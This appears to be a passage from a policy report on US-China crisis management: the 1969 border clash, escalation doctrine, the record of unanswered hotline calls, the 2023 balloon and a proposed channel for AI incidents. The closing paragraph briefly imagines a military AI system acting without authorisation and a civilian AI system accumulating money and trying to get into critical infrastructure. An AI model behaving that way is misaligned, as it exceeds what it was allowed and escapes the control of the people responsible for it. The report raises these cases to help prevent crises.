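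The crisis spread even though the fighting on the island stayed local. In August Soviet troops destroyed a Chinese border unit in Xinjiang, thousands of kilometres to the west. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport, and they agreed to hold border talks. Chinese leaders still feared a surprise attack, and in October many of them left Beijing and the army went on high alert. The talks nevertheless opened on 20 October, and there was no war.

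In the official Chinese account, Soviet troops intruded and fired first, and China counterattacked in self-defence. Chinese analysts who accept this can argue that a short, limited strike showed Moscow how heavy its losses would be if it invaded, and that China's restraint afterwards kept talks possible. Johnston reports that some Chinese analysts regard China's past uses of force in general as successful crisis management.

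In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, an American study for CNA, Michael Gerson (2010) accepts part of this. He thinks Mao meant the ambush to deter further Soviet pressure, but that it provoked more, and that Soviet threats, including nuclear ones, eventually pushed Beijing into negotiating. In his view, the crisis stopped short of war largely because China gave in and agreed to talks.

The Chinese historian Yang Kuisong also disagrees with the official account. He argues that Mao wanted a limited clash mainly to mobilise people at home during the Cultural Revolution, and did not expect Moscow to respond so strongly.

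Moscow had its own reasons to stop. A war with China could have lasted for years, and in early September the Nixon administration said publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the quarrel escalated. It is impossible to tell how much each of these considerations mattered. The sequence of events weakens the Chinese claim of success more than the outcome does. China chose the time and place of the first battle, prepared well and kept its aims small, as PLA writers now recommend. But it controlled the crisis that followed much less well, and seven months later its leaders were leaving their capital because they feared a nuclear attack.

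### Whether small signals deter China

The 1969 case could support the view that Beijing responds only to very strong pressure. Abram Shulsky made a similar argument about American policy in the RAND study *Deterrence Theory and Chinese Behavior* (2000). China had more than once used force against a stronger opponent, so its leaders did not back down just because the other side was more powerful. He argued that small American signals of resolve would not deter them, and that Washington might need to do something large and dramatic.

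Chinese scholars reject this argument, and some evidence supports them. The PLA's list of signals starts with public statements and exercises, and officers who learn to send small signals should also be able to notice them from others.

The evidence from the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 is mixed. As Shulsky would expect, Washington's mild reaction in 1995 did not prevent the missile firings of 1996, but the carriers it sent that year apparently did little to change China's exercises either. Washington's unclear position in 1995 may have mattered more than the weakness of its signals.

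Shulsky's advice also carries a risk, because a large early deployment is the move most likely to persuade Chinese commanders that an attack is coming, and some PLA writers would want to hit it before it was complete. Washington could reduce this danger by making a specific private threat and keeping its most threatening forces at a distance, but only if Chinese leaders believed the message.

### American confidence in controlling escalation

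American strategists have been at least as confident as Chinese ones that they could control a war. In 1965 Herman Kahn, of the Hudson Institute, published *On Escalation*, which arranged conflict on a ladder of 44 rungs. More than half of the rungs come after the first use of nuclear weapons. Kahn thought governments could bargain at each rung and stop, though he did not think climbing the ladder was safe.

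American governments acted on similar ideas. From 1965 Lyndon Johnson's administration gradually increased the bombing of North Vietnam, expecting Hanoi to give in before its losses became too great, but Hanoi did not. In 1974 Richard Nixon ordered the military to plan limited nuclear strikes so that the United States could end a war early, on acceptable terms and at the lowest possible level of conflict. Nixon's order was very close to the Chinese idea of war control, except that it involved nuclear weapons.

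Chinese strategists have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. Santoro finds that they have never believed anyone could control a nuclear exchange, and that the leadership has never delegated nuclear strategy to the PLA. China's rapid nuclear build-up may change this, although Chinese scholars deny that it will. For now, the PLA is more confident about conventional, cyber and space operations than about nuclear ones. But a conventional war with the United States could become nuclear even if China's leaders meant to keep it limited.

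The PLA also learns from American wars. The academy's 2013 textbook describes NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 as a case of gradual escalation. NATO bombed air defences and headquarters first, then communications, fuel, roads and bridges, and finally army units, power stations and industry, until Yugoslavia accepted its terms. The campaign is an odd model for a Chinese textbook, because many NATO leaders had expected it to last a few days and it took 78, and because American precision weapons hit the Chinese embassy after planners misidentified the building.

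The two sides could also be overconfident about cyberattacks in different ways. According to Johnston, PLA specialists tend to think that identifying an attacker is very difficult, so they may take risks, believing that nobody will trace an operation to China. American specialists are more confident that they can identify the attacker, so Washington may retaliate quickly, perhaps against the wrong country.

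### From doctrine to decisions

These texts do not show what China's leaders would do. Kaufman and Hartnett stress that most of the texts they studied discuss hypothetical countries in general terms, that few mention the PLA by name, and that they did not compare the texts with China's behaviour. Some of the most alarming passages may also express unusual views. Zhao and Zhao write that a country should sometimes provoke a small conflict to prevent a larger crisis later, and Kaufman and Hartnett could not determine how many officers agree with them.

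Other PLA writers favor more military restraint. They repeatedly insist that political aims come before military ones, and many cite the old maxim about restraint. General Liu warns that a military success can be a political failure if it leaves China isolated. In the 1999 and 2001 incidents, the civilian leaders quickly decided to protect relations with Washington, and the PLA did not treat either incident as the start of a quasi-war.

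But those leaders were not facing a loss of territory. Wang Yong, of the National Defense University, and a co-author argue that the ordinary rules of crisis management stop applying once a crisis threatens China's core interests. Chinese officials and analysts have also implied to Johnston that if an opponent fired the "first shot" in a territorial dispute, Chinese leaders might decide that they had to use force to make it back down. The first shot could be a warning shot, or even the use of navy ships where both sides had previously used coast guards.

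The doctrine would probably influence such a decision through the plans the PLA offers. Leaders under pressure choose mostly among options their officers have already prepared, and officers trained to act early will tend to prepare options for doing so. Some Americans in the joint project thought Chinese leaders never reconsidered the military's plan in 1996. If so, even a cautious leader in Beijing could approve a deployment as a deterrent without asking how Washington would see it.

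## Why crisis hotlines have gone unanswered

A government that wants to know how the other side sees a deployment could telephone and ask. The usual view is that Washington values direct lines for this purpose and Beijing does not, and here the record supports it fairly well. The two governments have set up several crisis channels since 1998, but when something went wrong, Chinese leaders and officers often did not answer.

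### Three channels

The leaders' line, which connects the two presidents, goes back to 1997, when Bill Clinton told reporters, with Jiang Zemin beside him, that it would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022). The two foreign ministers announced the secure link in April 1998, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders*, a history of these channels (Freeman and McFarland, 2026).

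The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 provides only for meetings, so neither side can use it to reach the other in an emergency. At these meetings, American and Chinese officers review close encounters between their ships and aircraft and discuss how to make them safer. They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026).

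The defence telephone link connects the two defence ministries. American officials wanted it because their existing contacts were too slow. One complained that nobody could activate those contacts at five minutes' notice or on a weekend, DefenceTalk reported. The negotiations took years but sped up after President George W. Bush raised the matter with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, and the two ministries reached agreement in February 2008. They added video calls in 2015.

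The link's notice period cannot explain the unanswered calls, though it has given the link a reputation for being useless in an emergency. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a call requires 48 hours' notice, but this rule applies to ordinary calls. Under the agreed procedures, which the USC U.S.-China Institute has published, one side proposes a call with that much notice, and the two sides then choose the callers and a time. In a crisis, "a call may be requested without advance notice". The link still guarantees little, since even in a crisis one side can only ask for a conversation, and the other has to find someone willing to have it.

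### When contact failed

There are four well-known failures:

- In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang would not take Clinton's call for several days. Beijing also suspended military contacts.
- In April 2001, after the collision near Hainan, Chinese officials left American calls unanswered for about 12 hours.
- In August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart. Beijing then cancelled several military talks.
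- In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined a call from Austin on the defence link.

Accounts differ on how long the silence lasted after the 2001 collision. The Pacific Forum says 24 hours, but Freeman and McFarland's figure of 12 fits the known events better, because the planes collided in the morning and a Chinese assistant foreign minister met the American ambassador that evening. It is also unclear whether anyone tried the leaders' hotline, since Karson and Koh write that calls on it went unanswered, while the Pacific Forum says the two sides did not use it. The better-documented calls went from the American embassy to the Chinese foreign ministry, so the case is weak evidence about the hotline.

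On 5 August 2022 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, and neither the defence link nor the leaders' line was among them. Three of the measures cancelled military meetings: a talk between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement. The other five suspended cooperation on matters such as drugs, crime and climate change. The announcement therefore does not support the claim, still made in news reports such as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* (November 2026), that Beijing suspended "the hotline" that month.

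The confusion may come from the first item. In a more literal translation by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, China cancelled a "phone call" between the two countries' theatre commanders, the officers who run operations in a region. A reader could easily mistake this for the defence link. The Americans could not get through that week anyway, so the distinction made little practical difference, but it shows that Beijing can leave a crisis channel formally open and not answer it.

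The defence link has worked at least once when it was needed. In autumn 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might start a confrontation before the election, Milley used the link to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming.

The United States has also cut contacts. After the 2001 collision, the two militaries had very little contact for nearly two years, largely because Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted visits and meetings. Restricting these is less dangerous than refusing a call during an incident.

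### Why Beijing does not answer

People who have studied these episodes offer at least five explanations. They are not exclusive, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A reliable line would encourage risky American operations | Silence mainly after incidents involving American forces near China |
| Silence is itself a signal | Open refusals, with conditions for resuming contact |
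| Officials cannot speak before the leaders have decided | Short silences after a surprise, and none when the leaders had time to prepare |
| Chinese leaders distrust Washington or fear a hostile conversation | Silence when they think the American action was deliberate |
| The leaders are away | Silence only while they are travelling or hard to reach |

The title of Freeman and McFarland's article refers to the first of these. A driver who feels safe in a seat belt may drive faster, and an American commander who can count on a quick call after a collision may send his planes closer to China. In the Quincy Institute's 2024 paper, Swaine likewise reports that when Chinese officials hear American proposals for crisis management, they tend to suspect that Washington wants to continue the activities that cause the crises. China's public statements fit this suspicion. After the maritime talks in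 Hawaii, its military praised communication between the two forces and in the same statement condemned American "close-in reconnaissance", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026).

This argument fits the 2001 collision, which happened during the kind of flight Beijing wanted to stop. It does not fit the embassy bombing or the balloon, because neither involved an American patrol near China. If Beijing left calls unanswered in 2001 to discourage the patrols, the tactic failed, since the surveillance flights resumed within weeks. The argument probably better explains why Beijing was slow to agree to these channels than why it did not answer in any particular crisis.

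The idea that silence is a signal fits 2022 and 2023 much better. Beijing published its list of cancelled talks, which it would have had no reason to do if officials had merely been slow to respond. After Wei declined Austin's call, the Chinese defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Later in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues*, Beijing said formal meetings with Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, were impossible while he was under American sanctions. Washington replied that the sanctions did not prevent a meeting. China agreed to restore the cancelled talks when Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden that November. In each case China refused openly and gave a political reason, and contact returned when relations improved.

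In 2001 there was no announcement, and the need to wait for a decision is a more convincing explanation for the hours when calls went unanswered. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders travel down more easily than information travels up. A junior Chinese official who talks to Americans on his own initiative also risks being accused of acting under foreign influence. Everyone is therefore safest saying nothing until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

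Wu Baiyi's account of 1999 supports this explanation only for the first few hours, when the leaders knew very little. They decided on their demands that same morning, yet Jiang did not speak to Clinton until 14 May. Surprise cannot explain the unanswered calls of August 2022 either, because Beijing had known of Pelosi's plans for about two weeks, enough time to decide who would answer the telephone and what he would say.

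Distrust helps explain the rest of the delay in 1999, since China's leaders believed the attack was deliberate. If Clinton had ordered the bombing, his apology was a lie, and if rogue officers had arranged it, he did not control his own forces. Either way, Jiang had little to learn from talking to him. On a call, Jiang would also have had to respond immediately to an apology that his government considered inadequate. He took the call four days after Clinton apologised publicly, which fits this explanation and the idea that the delay was a signal equally well.

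Distrust alone is not enough to stop a call, however. In autumn 2020 Chinese leaders distrusted Washington so much that they feared an attack, but they still took Milley's call. One reason may be that they had some idea of what he would say. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon had already learned of Chinese worries.

The simplest explanation is that the leaders were away. The main evidence is a story told by Condoleezza Rice, national security adviser in 2001. Quoted in Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*, she recalls more than 12 hours of silence from Beijing. She finally found her Chinese counterpart in Argentina, where the hosts took a telephone to him at a barbecue, and she begged him to get his leaders to take the American call. But Jiang left for Latin America only on 4 April, three days after the collision. If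 the official was travelling with him, Rice's call came well after the first silence, so the leaders' absence cannot explain that silence. Weekends may have caused some delay, since the embassy bombing, the collision and the shooting down of the balloon all happened on a Saturday or Sunday in Beijing, but Wei's ministry did not claim that nobody was at work.

The silence in 2001 seems to have come mostly from officials waiting for instructions, while the silences in 2022 and 2023 look deliberate. The 1999 case was probably some of both. To improve the channel, Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes a text-only line, like the first one between Washington and Moscow. A duty officer in Beijing could confirm that a message had arrived without answering it, and the leaders could take their time over the reply. Such a line would help a good deal if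 officials are waiting for a decision, but very little if the leaders have decided to say nothing.

### Whether Beijing would answer if war were close

Chinese leaders thought an American attack was imminent when they took Milley's call, the one they are known to have taken, but not during any of the four failures. Freeman and McFarland suggest that the two governments may differ over what counts as a real crisis, and that Beijing welcomed Milley's call because this time it thought war was possible. If they are right, Beijing may be more likely to answer in a truly dangerous confrontation than the four failures lead Americans to fear.

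It would be unwise to rely on this, because it rests on one telephone call in which Milley was offering reassurance. A Chinese minister might be less willing to answer if he expected a warning. In March 1969, however, after the second battle on Zhenbao Island, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone the Chinese leadership, and the Chinese operator refused to connect him. Beijing then told Moscow to use diplomatic channels. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, and its government is far more orderly now, but the case shows that the risk of war does not guarantee an answer.

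Chinese scholars also point out that China's position differs from the Soviet Union's. When Americans think of a hotline, they have in mind the one between Washington and Moscow, which the two sides used dozens of times. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the Soviet Union and the United States were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so cannot safely be as open. Secrecy does help a weaker side to some extent, but a telephone call need not reveal anything about a country's forces, so his argument applies better to inspections and data exchanges than to hotlines.

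### The memorandum and the working group of 2026

The channels slowly came back into use after the 2023 summit. Biden and Xi had agreed that the theatre commanders would talk by telephone, but the U.S. Department of Defense (2024) was still pressing for those calls the following May. Around the end of August 2026, General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, in Canada. It was the first contact at their level in about two years.

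In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Beijing announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the memorandum separately from the eight agreed outcomes, one of which was a channel for AI incidents. The White House left it off its own list. According to *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*, a report by Taiwan's UDN, Beijing did not explain whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set rules for using the existing ones or define which events should lead to a call.

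By mid-November the memorandum was progressing slowly. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarising a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources, wrote that China had proposed it and was keen to sign, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover.

In the usual account, Washington asks for crisis agreements and Beijing resists them. The roles were reversed in autumn 2026, but this may be less of a change than it seems. Freeman and McFarland find that Beijing has often negotiated crisis agreements to repair relations after a bad period. Talks on the leaders' line followed the Taiwan crisis of 1996, and two memoranda on military safety followed a quarrel over hacking in 2014. Beijing's eagerness to sign another agreement shows that it wanted better relations that autumn, but is weak evidence that a Chinese minister would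 answer the phone during a crisis.

The two militaries' crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. China's defence ministry counts this as the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. Some reports called it the first, but it was only the first since the September announcement. The group first met in October 2020, by video, and the two sides agreed then that they needed ways to communicate quickly in a crisis, according to an American release carried by Defense-Aerospace. Wei declined Austin's call a little over two years later.

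The two ministries described the November meeting differently. The Pentagon said the delegations had discussed practical measures to reduce risk, additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly. The Chinese spokesman, Chen Xi, said they had discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed, strengthen communication and avoid miscalculation. Washington emphasized tools and Beijing emphasized the state of the relationship, as each tends to do. Both statements are short, and neither reports a specific agreement. A Pentagon office director led the American side and a senior colonel represented the Chinese military, both fairly junior officials who can write good procedures but would not decide whether to use them.

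### Swaine's case for more than a telephone

Long before the November meeting, the Hudson Institute commentary *A Military Hotline Would Mean Little* argued that a hotline could not overcome differences in how the two defence establishments respond to emergencies. Swaine makes a more constructive version of this argument in the Quincy Institute's 2024 paper. The existing agreements mostly deal with ships and planes that come too close to each other. They do little for the senior leaders who would have to manage a serious crisis, and who may misread the other side's moves before anyone thinks of calling. The American players in his simulation who moved a carrier to calm things down did not realise they needed to explain the move, so a hotline would not have helped them.

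He proposes several things that the two governments should set up in advance:

- A dialogue on two levels. Senior officials would discuss the policies that cause crises, and defence officials, with civilian help, would work on how to manage them.
- A shared manual with procedures, examples of past crises that got out of control, and a glossary of the terms each side uses to warn or threaten.
- A "non-conversation" channel, in which trusted officials or former officials who know each other well could explain their governments' signals without committing anyone.
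- Trained crisis managers on each side, who would advise their own leaders and run exercises together in an unofficial working group.
- Links between the two militaries' operational headquarters, staffed around the clock.

The last item is a kind of hotline, so Swaine does see a use for hotlines, but he thinks they need people at both ends who already understand each other. The events of 2020 give this view some support, since unofficial contacts helped Milley's call succeed.

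His proposals also have a serious weakness, which is that Beijing finds meetings even easier to cancel than telephone lines. All three military items on its August 2022 list were talks. Swaine lists 13 official dialogues that could have helped in a crisis, drawing partly on the Chinese scholar Zhang Tuosheng, and none has a date later than 2020. The maritime and defence policy talks have since resumed, but a standing working group is unreliable if Beijing suspends it whenever it is angry. Personal channels have a similar problem, because a Chinese official who is afraid of seeming too close to foreigners will not want to be the Americans' trusted contact.

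The manual would hold up better if the meetings were suspended, because officers would still know what it had taught them about how the other side reads a carrier's movements. The glossary is a more doubtful idea. In 2001 the two governments settled partly because "very sorry" could sound like an apology in Beijing but not in Washington. Fixing the meaning of such phrases might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would also remove a useful ambiguity.

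Swaine's two-level dialogue tries to deal with the deeper disagreement. Beijing wants to talk about preventing crises, by which it largely means fewer American patrols and less American support for Taiwan, while Washington wants to talk about managing the crises that happen anyway. Swaine thinks Beijing is unlikely to go far on management in official talks unless Washington seriously discusses the causes of crises, and the word "prevention" in the title of the proposed memorandum suggests that Beijing has not changed its mind. American officials could discuss the causes without promising to change any policy, but Beijing might then decide the talks were pointless and stop attending.

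## Whether ideas about crisis explain what governments do

The dispute over prevention and management shows that American and Chinese officials want different things from talks about crises. The usual account is that their ideas of crisis also determine what the two governments do once a crisis has begun. This is a stronger claim, and it is right only if the two sides hold different ideas of crisis, their leaders act on those ideas, and no other explanation fits their behaviour equally well.

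### How far the ideas differ

The best recent evidence for a difference comes from the simulations behind the Quincy Institute's 2026 manual. They suggest that Americans start with the immediate problem, while Chinese leaders start with its context. Chinese leaders ask who is to blame and whether the event could have been an accident. They also consider how close it was to Chinese territory or to an important political date, whether the other side has overreacted, and whether a third country such as Japan did something at about the same time. They then settle on principles for handling the crisis, and contact Washington only after that.

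But the specialists agree on much. Johnston reports that in 2003 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations advised leaders to seek a peaceful settlement and not to think about punishing the other side. By 2007 the Carnegie Endowment and the China Foundation had accepted a version of the eight rules of prudence, including the warning against moralising conflicts of interest. So Chinese experts formally advise against moralising, the habit Americans most often attribute to China's leaders.

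Opinion also varies within each country. Swaine describes two extreme types of leader, one who thinks wars come from a lack of resolve and one who thinks they come from threats that provoke more threats. He places most leaders between the two. Some American officials preferred nuclear threats as safer, because a president might lose control of conventional forces he used as a signal, while others wanted to avoid nuclear threats and bluffs altogether.

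Early in the simulated crises, the Chinese players also tried to agree with the Americans on three principles: neither side should benefit at the other's expense, each should give full notice before acting, and nobody should change the situation on the ground in the long term. Swaine admits that some Americans would see this as manipulation, but it is still an odd opening for a side looking for advantage, and the usual account would not predict it. The two sides do seem to ask their questions in a different order, but this is a much smaller difference than having opposite ideas of what a crisis is for.

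### Whether leaders act on them

Chinese leaders quoted the old maxim about just grounds, advantage and restraint in their guidelines for the 2001 collision, which is the strongest evidence that they act on their ideas about crisis. Johnston doubts that the maxim constrains them, since they may only use it to justify behaviour that breaks it, as Americans sometimes use the language of American exceptionalism.

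He finds a similar problem with *da ju*, the "overall situation", which means the Communist Party's general political and strategic goals. Officials are supposed to put these goals ahead of narrower interests. Some Chinese specialists think this produces restraint, since a leader who needs good relations with a country will not ruin them over one incident. But a leader could also use *da ju* to justify a fight he expected to lose, by arguing that standing up to a stronger power would help the party in the long run. Because *da ju* can support both restraint and escalation, it is of little use in predicting which a leader will choose.

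It is also unclear whose ideas the evidence describes, since the scholars' views may not have reached the top leadership. In his 2023 article, Swaine warns against applying the record of the Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping years to today's leaders, and against drawing conclusions from simulations or dialogues alone. Some Chinese observers told him that sudden escalation was typical of Mao and Deng, who dominated decisions and were perhaps less averse to risk. Simulations are a limited guide because the players don't risk losing their jobs or their country's territory.

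These warnings apply to Swaine's manual too. It combines simulations with historical cases, which helps where the two agree, but he says that simulations revealed most of the signalling problems on his list. In 2023 he described some of his findings as hypotheses to examine more closely, and it is sensible to read many of the manual's findings the same way.

### Counting the use of force

Counts of disputes could help here, because they measure what governments did. The best-known count for China is Johnston's *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (The China Quarterly, 1998). Swaine summarises it as finding that China was more inclined than most other major powers to use limited force during the Cold War, especially as part of bargaining in a crisis.

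Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) define a militarized interstate dispute, the unit in Johnston's title, as a case in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force, short of war, against another state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. Their data set has more than 2,000 such disputes between 1816 and 1992, ranging from threats to combat.

Johnston's finding is compatible with Swaine's statement that the United States has used or threatened force in crises more often than any other power. Swaine's statement is about how often a government uses or threatens force, and Johnston's finding is about how readily it uses force. The United States has forces and allies around the world, so it has many more occasions to make threats. Several observers whom Swaine cites also think that China has been more inclined to use force than merely to threaten it, whereas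 Western governments often stop at the threat. Any count that includes threats will therefore make the American total look larger.

The underlying data are also poor. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* proposes changes to more than 72 per cent of the original data. It would remove 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent, because some contain no incident that fits the definition, some belong with other disputes, and 19 have no available source. *Militarized Interstate Confrontations (MIC) Dataset* (Gibler and Miller 2023) reports an "overwhelming number of errors". These findings are for the whole data set, not for China specifically, so they do not refute Johnston's comparison, but it should be repeated with corrected data. The comparison is also limited by its period, which ends in 1992 and mainly covers the Mao and Deng years that Swaine warns about.

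Even accurate counts would not explain why China fought. In the International Crisis Behavior database, used in Johnston's 2016 article, China responded mainly with violence in 50 per cent of the crises where the main threat was to territory, and in 33 per cent of the others. Most of China's crises involved territory. In this respect China resembled India, a democracy that also emerged from foreign domination in the 1940s with disputed borders. Johnston suggests that new states often need to establish control over their boundaries, and that nationalism based on memories of colonial victimhood can have a similar effect. China's borders may therefore explain its record as much as its ideas about crises do, though there are few cases.

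### Four other explanations

A weaker government may have to show more resolve to be taken seriously. If this explains China's firmness, we would expect Beijing to become less firm as it grows stronger, and Washington to show similar firmness when it feels outmatched. Many Chinese specialists do assume that China is the weaker side, and some told Johnston that weak states should be less bound by the rules of crisis management. In the 1970s, American intelligence analysts similarly explained China's 1969 attack on Soviet troops as an effort not to look weak when a stronger power was trying to intimidate it.

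But China has also fought weaker neighbours, as in Vietnam in 1979, and the United States worries constantly about its own resolve though it is the strongest power. Johnston noticed in 2016 that China's sense of weakness had outlasted much of its actual weakness. If so, that sense has become an idea separate from China's real position, and the rival explanation is closer to the usual account than it first appears.

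Another possibility is that any injured government demands an acknowledgement, while the government that did the damage calls it an accident and asks for calm. China was the injured party in both the embassy bombing and the 2001 collision, so these cases do not show whether its response came from a Chinese habit of standing on principle or from being the injured party. A fair test needs a case in which Washington was the injured party.

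Institutions could matter more than either, since they determine who decides, how quickly and with what information. Johnston found Chinese specialists complaining that collective leadership after Deng slowed decisions because leaders had to reach a consensus. In 2000 the party set up a leading group on national security, but agencies sent it problems without options for solving them. The Central Military Commission would not take direction from the State Council, the civilian government. Americans waiting for a reply could easily mistake such a delay for a principled refusal.

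Power in China is now much more concentrated in Xi Jinping. If institutions explain China's behaviour, it should now respond faster and more consistently, but perhaps on worse information. The 2026 manual gives some support to both predictions. Swaine thinks decisions have probably become somewhat quicker, and insiders say senior civilians can probably watch live video from the scene of an incident. But subordinates still delay or hide bad news, military and civilian intelligence remain separate, and local units sometimes act without approval. Officials may also be unwilling to lead negotiations in which China makes concessions, for fear of harming their careers. Xi himself may not be involved at first. The head of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Office probably decides whether to inform him, and one well-informed Chinese contact thought Xi would become involved only if someone had died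 or shots had been fired.

Swaine lists different weaknesses on the American side. Officials tend to interpret a slow Chinese reply as hostile. They press for an early call between the presidents, which can force the Chinese president to take a hard public line before his government has decided what it wants. They may dismiss a verbal warning as a bluff if no Chinese forces have moved, and they often overlook Beijing's distinction between sending its coast guard and sending its navy. A small group of advisers under pressure may also stop questioning its assumptions, as happened before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the Iraq war of 2003.

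Congress and the press add to these problems. Robert Suettinger, in his chapter on the 1995–96 crisis, thinks the Clinton administration sent the carriers partly to satisfy members of Congress who wanted a harder policy. If the institutional explanation is right, American policy in a crisis should harden when Congress and reporters are paying attention, whatever theory of crisis the president holds.

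Many of the faults in Swaine's two lists concern information, delay and office politics. He includes ideas too, above all the Chinese tendency to moralise, but he also calls moralising a political tool for influencing opinion at home and abroad. His diagnosis therefore supports the institutional explanation at least as much as it supports the usual account.

Domestic opinion may also stop leaders from backing down. If so, each government should be most flexible while an incident is still secret or while it can control the news. Chinese participants at the 2004 meeting said that public pressure had become a far more serious problem for their leaders than for American ones. Yet Swaine found no solid evidence that it had affected Beijing's decisions in 1995–96. Domestic opinion can also make it harder for leaders to escalate. According to Suettinger, President Dwight Eisenhower was freer to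 act against China in 1954–55, when Congress and the public were strongly anti-communist, than in 1958, when he faced a Democratic Congress and a public worried about his nuclear threats.

### The balloon of 2023

The roles were reversed in early 2023. On 28 January a Chinese high-altitude balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. It crossed into Canada and came back over the northern United States on 31 January. President Joe Biden asked for military options, but his commanders advised against shooting it down over land because the debris could hurt people. American officials protested privately to the Chinese embassy on 1 February. By then people in Montana had seen the balloon, and on 2 February the Pentagon announced that it was tracking a Chinese surveillance balloon.

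Beijing's first public response, on 3 February, was cautious. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said China was checking the reports, had no intention of violating anyone's airspace and hoped both sides would handle the matter calmly. Later that day the ministry said the balloon was a civilian airship used mainly for weather research and that winds had blown it far off course. The ministry expressed regret for the unintended entry, blamed force majeure and promised to keep communicating with Washington. The Chinese text used *yihan* (regret), a weaker word than Beijing had wanted from the Americans in 1999 and 2001.

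Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to make the first visit to Beijing by an American secretary of state since 2018. He postponed the trip and telephoned Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, to say that the balloon was an irresponsible act and a clear violation of American sovereignty and international law. Wang replied that the two sides should communicate promptly and avoid misjudgements.

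On 4 February an American F-22 fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. China's foreign ministry protested that it had asked Washington to act calmly, professionally and with restraint. It called the use of force an overreaction and reserved the right to respond further. This was when Wei Fenghe refused Lloyd Austin's call.

The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 on 9 February to condemn China. The next day the Commerce Department restricted exports to six Chinese organisations that it linked to the balloon programme. Beijing accused the United States of flying balloons over China more than ten times since the start of 2022, which Washington denied. When Blinken met Wang in Munich on 18 February, he said such an intrusion must never happen again, and Wang did not apologise. Blinken finally went to Beijing in June. At the end of that month the Pentagon said the balloon had not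 collected intelligence while crossing the United States, though Washington still maintained that China had built it for spying.

The episode best supports the injured-party explanation. Until the shoot-down, each government behaved much as the other had in 1999. Washington announced its conclusion before recovering any of the equipment, appealed to sovereignty and called off a high-level meeting. Beijing said there had been an error, expressed regret and asked for calm. Its explanation sounded like an excuse in Washington, much as the American explanations had in Beijing. Once the Americans had destroyed the balloon, Beijing could present itself as the injured party, and its tone changed within a day. But the two governments did not fully exchange roles. Washington did not require an apology before resuming talks, and Blinken eventually went to Beijing without one.

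Publicity and domestic politics seem to have mattered as well. The administration had known about the balloon for days, but it postponed Blinken's visit only after the public found out and Republicans were attacking Biden for not shooting it down. The timing does not prove that politics caused the postponement, since officials had also been learning more about the balloon's route. American officials later said that several Chinese balloons had crossed the country in earlier years without causing a quarrel, but they identified those flights only afterwards, so those cases are weak evidence about the effect of keeping an incident secret.

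The evidence on Chinese institutions is weaker. Biden said in June that Xi had not known where the balloon was and had been embarrassed by it. His account fits Swaine's description of a system in which subordinates act without approval and hide their mistakes, but it was an American president's opinion about events inside the Chinese government.

The idea that the weaker side must show more resolve explained events least well. China, the weaker power, began by expressing regret, and the United States used force. Wei's refusal to take the call could count as a show of resolve, but by then Beijing had a new grievance, which explains the refusal just as well.

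One part of the usual account still held when the roles changed, in that Washington kept trying to talk even as the injured party. Blinken telephoned Wang the day before Austin's call, when only Washington had a grievance. Austin's call is weaker evidence, because American forces had just shot something down, and a government that has just used force has an obvious reason to explain itself.

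## What would count as a crisis over AI, and the channel meant to handle it

Both governments could see the balloon in 2023, but in a confrontation over AI, officials might have to respond to a computer intrusion whose source they cannot identify, or to a rival's progress that they can only estimate.

An AI incident is an unintended or harmful action by an AI system that another state may notice. Most incidents will never become crises. An AI-capability crisis is a crisis or near crisis over what an AI system has done, or over what one side believes the other's systems can do or soon will. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It might help in some AI-capability crises, but others would begin without any incident to report.

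### Three triggers

An AI system might act without authorisation. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American military system that malfunctions, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered what the system was doing. He also describes a civilian system in a third country that starts accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, in which case Beijing might call Washington.

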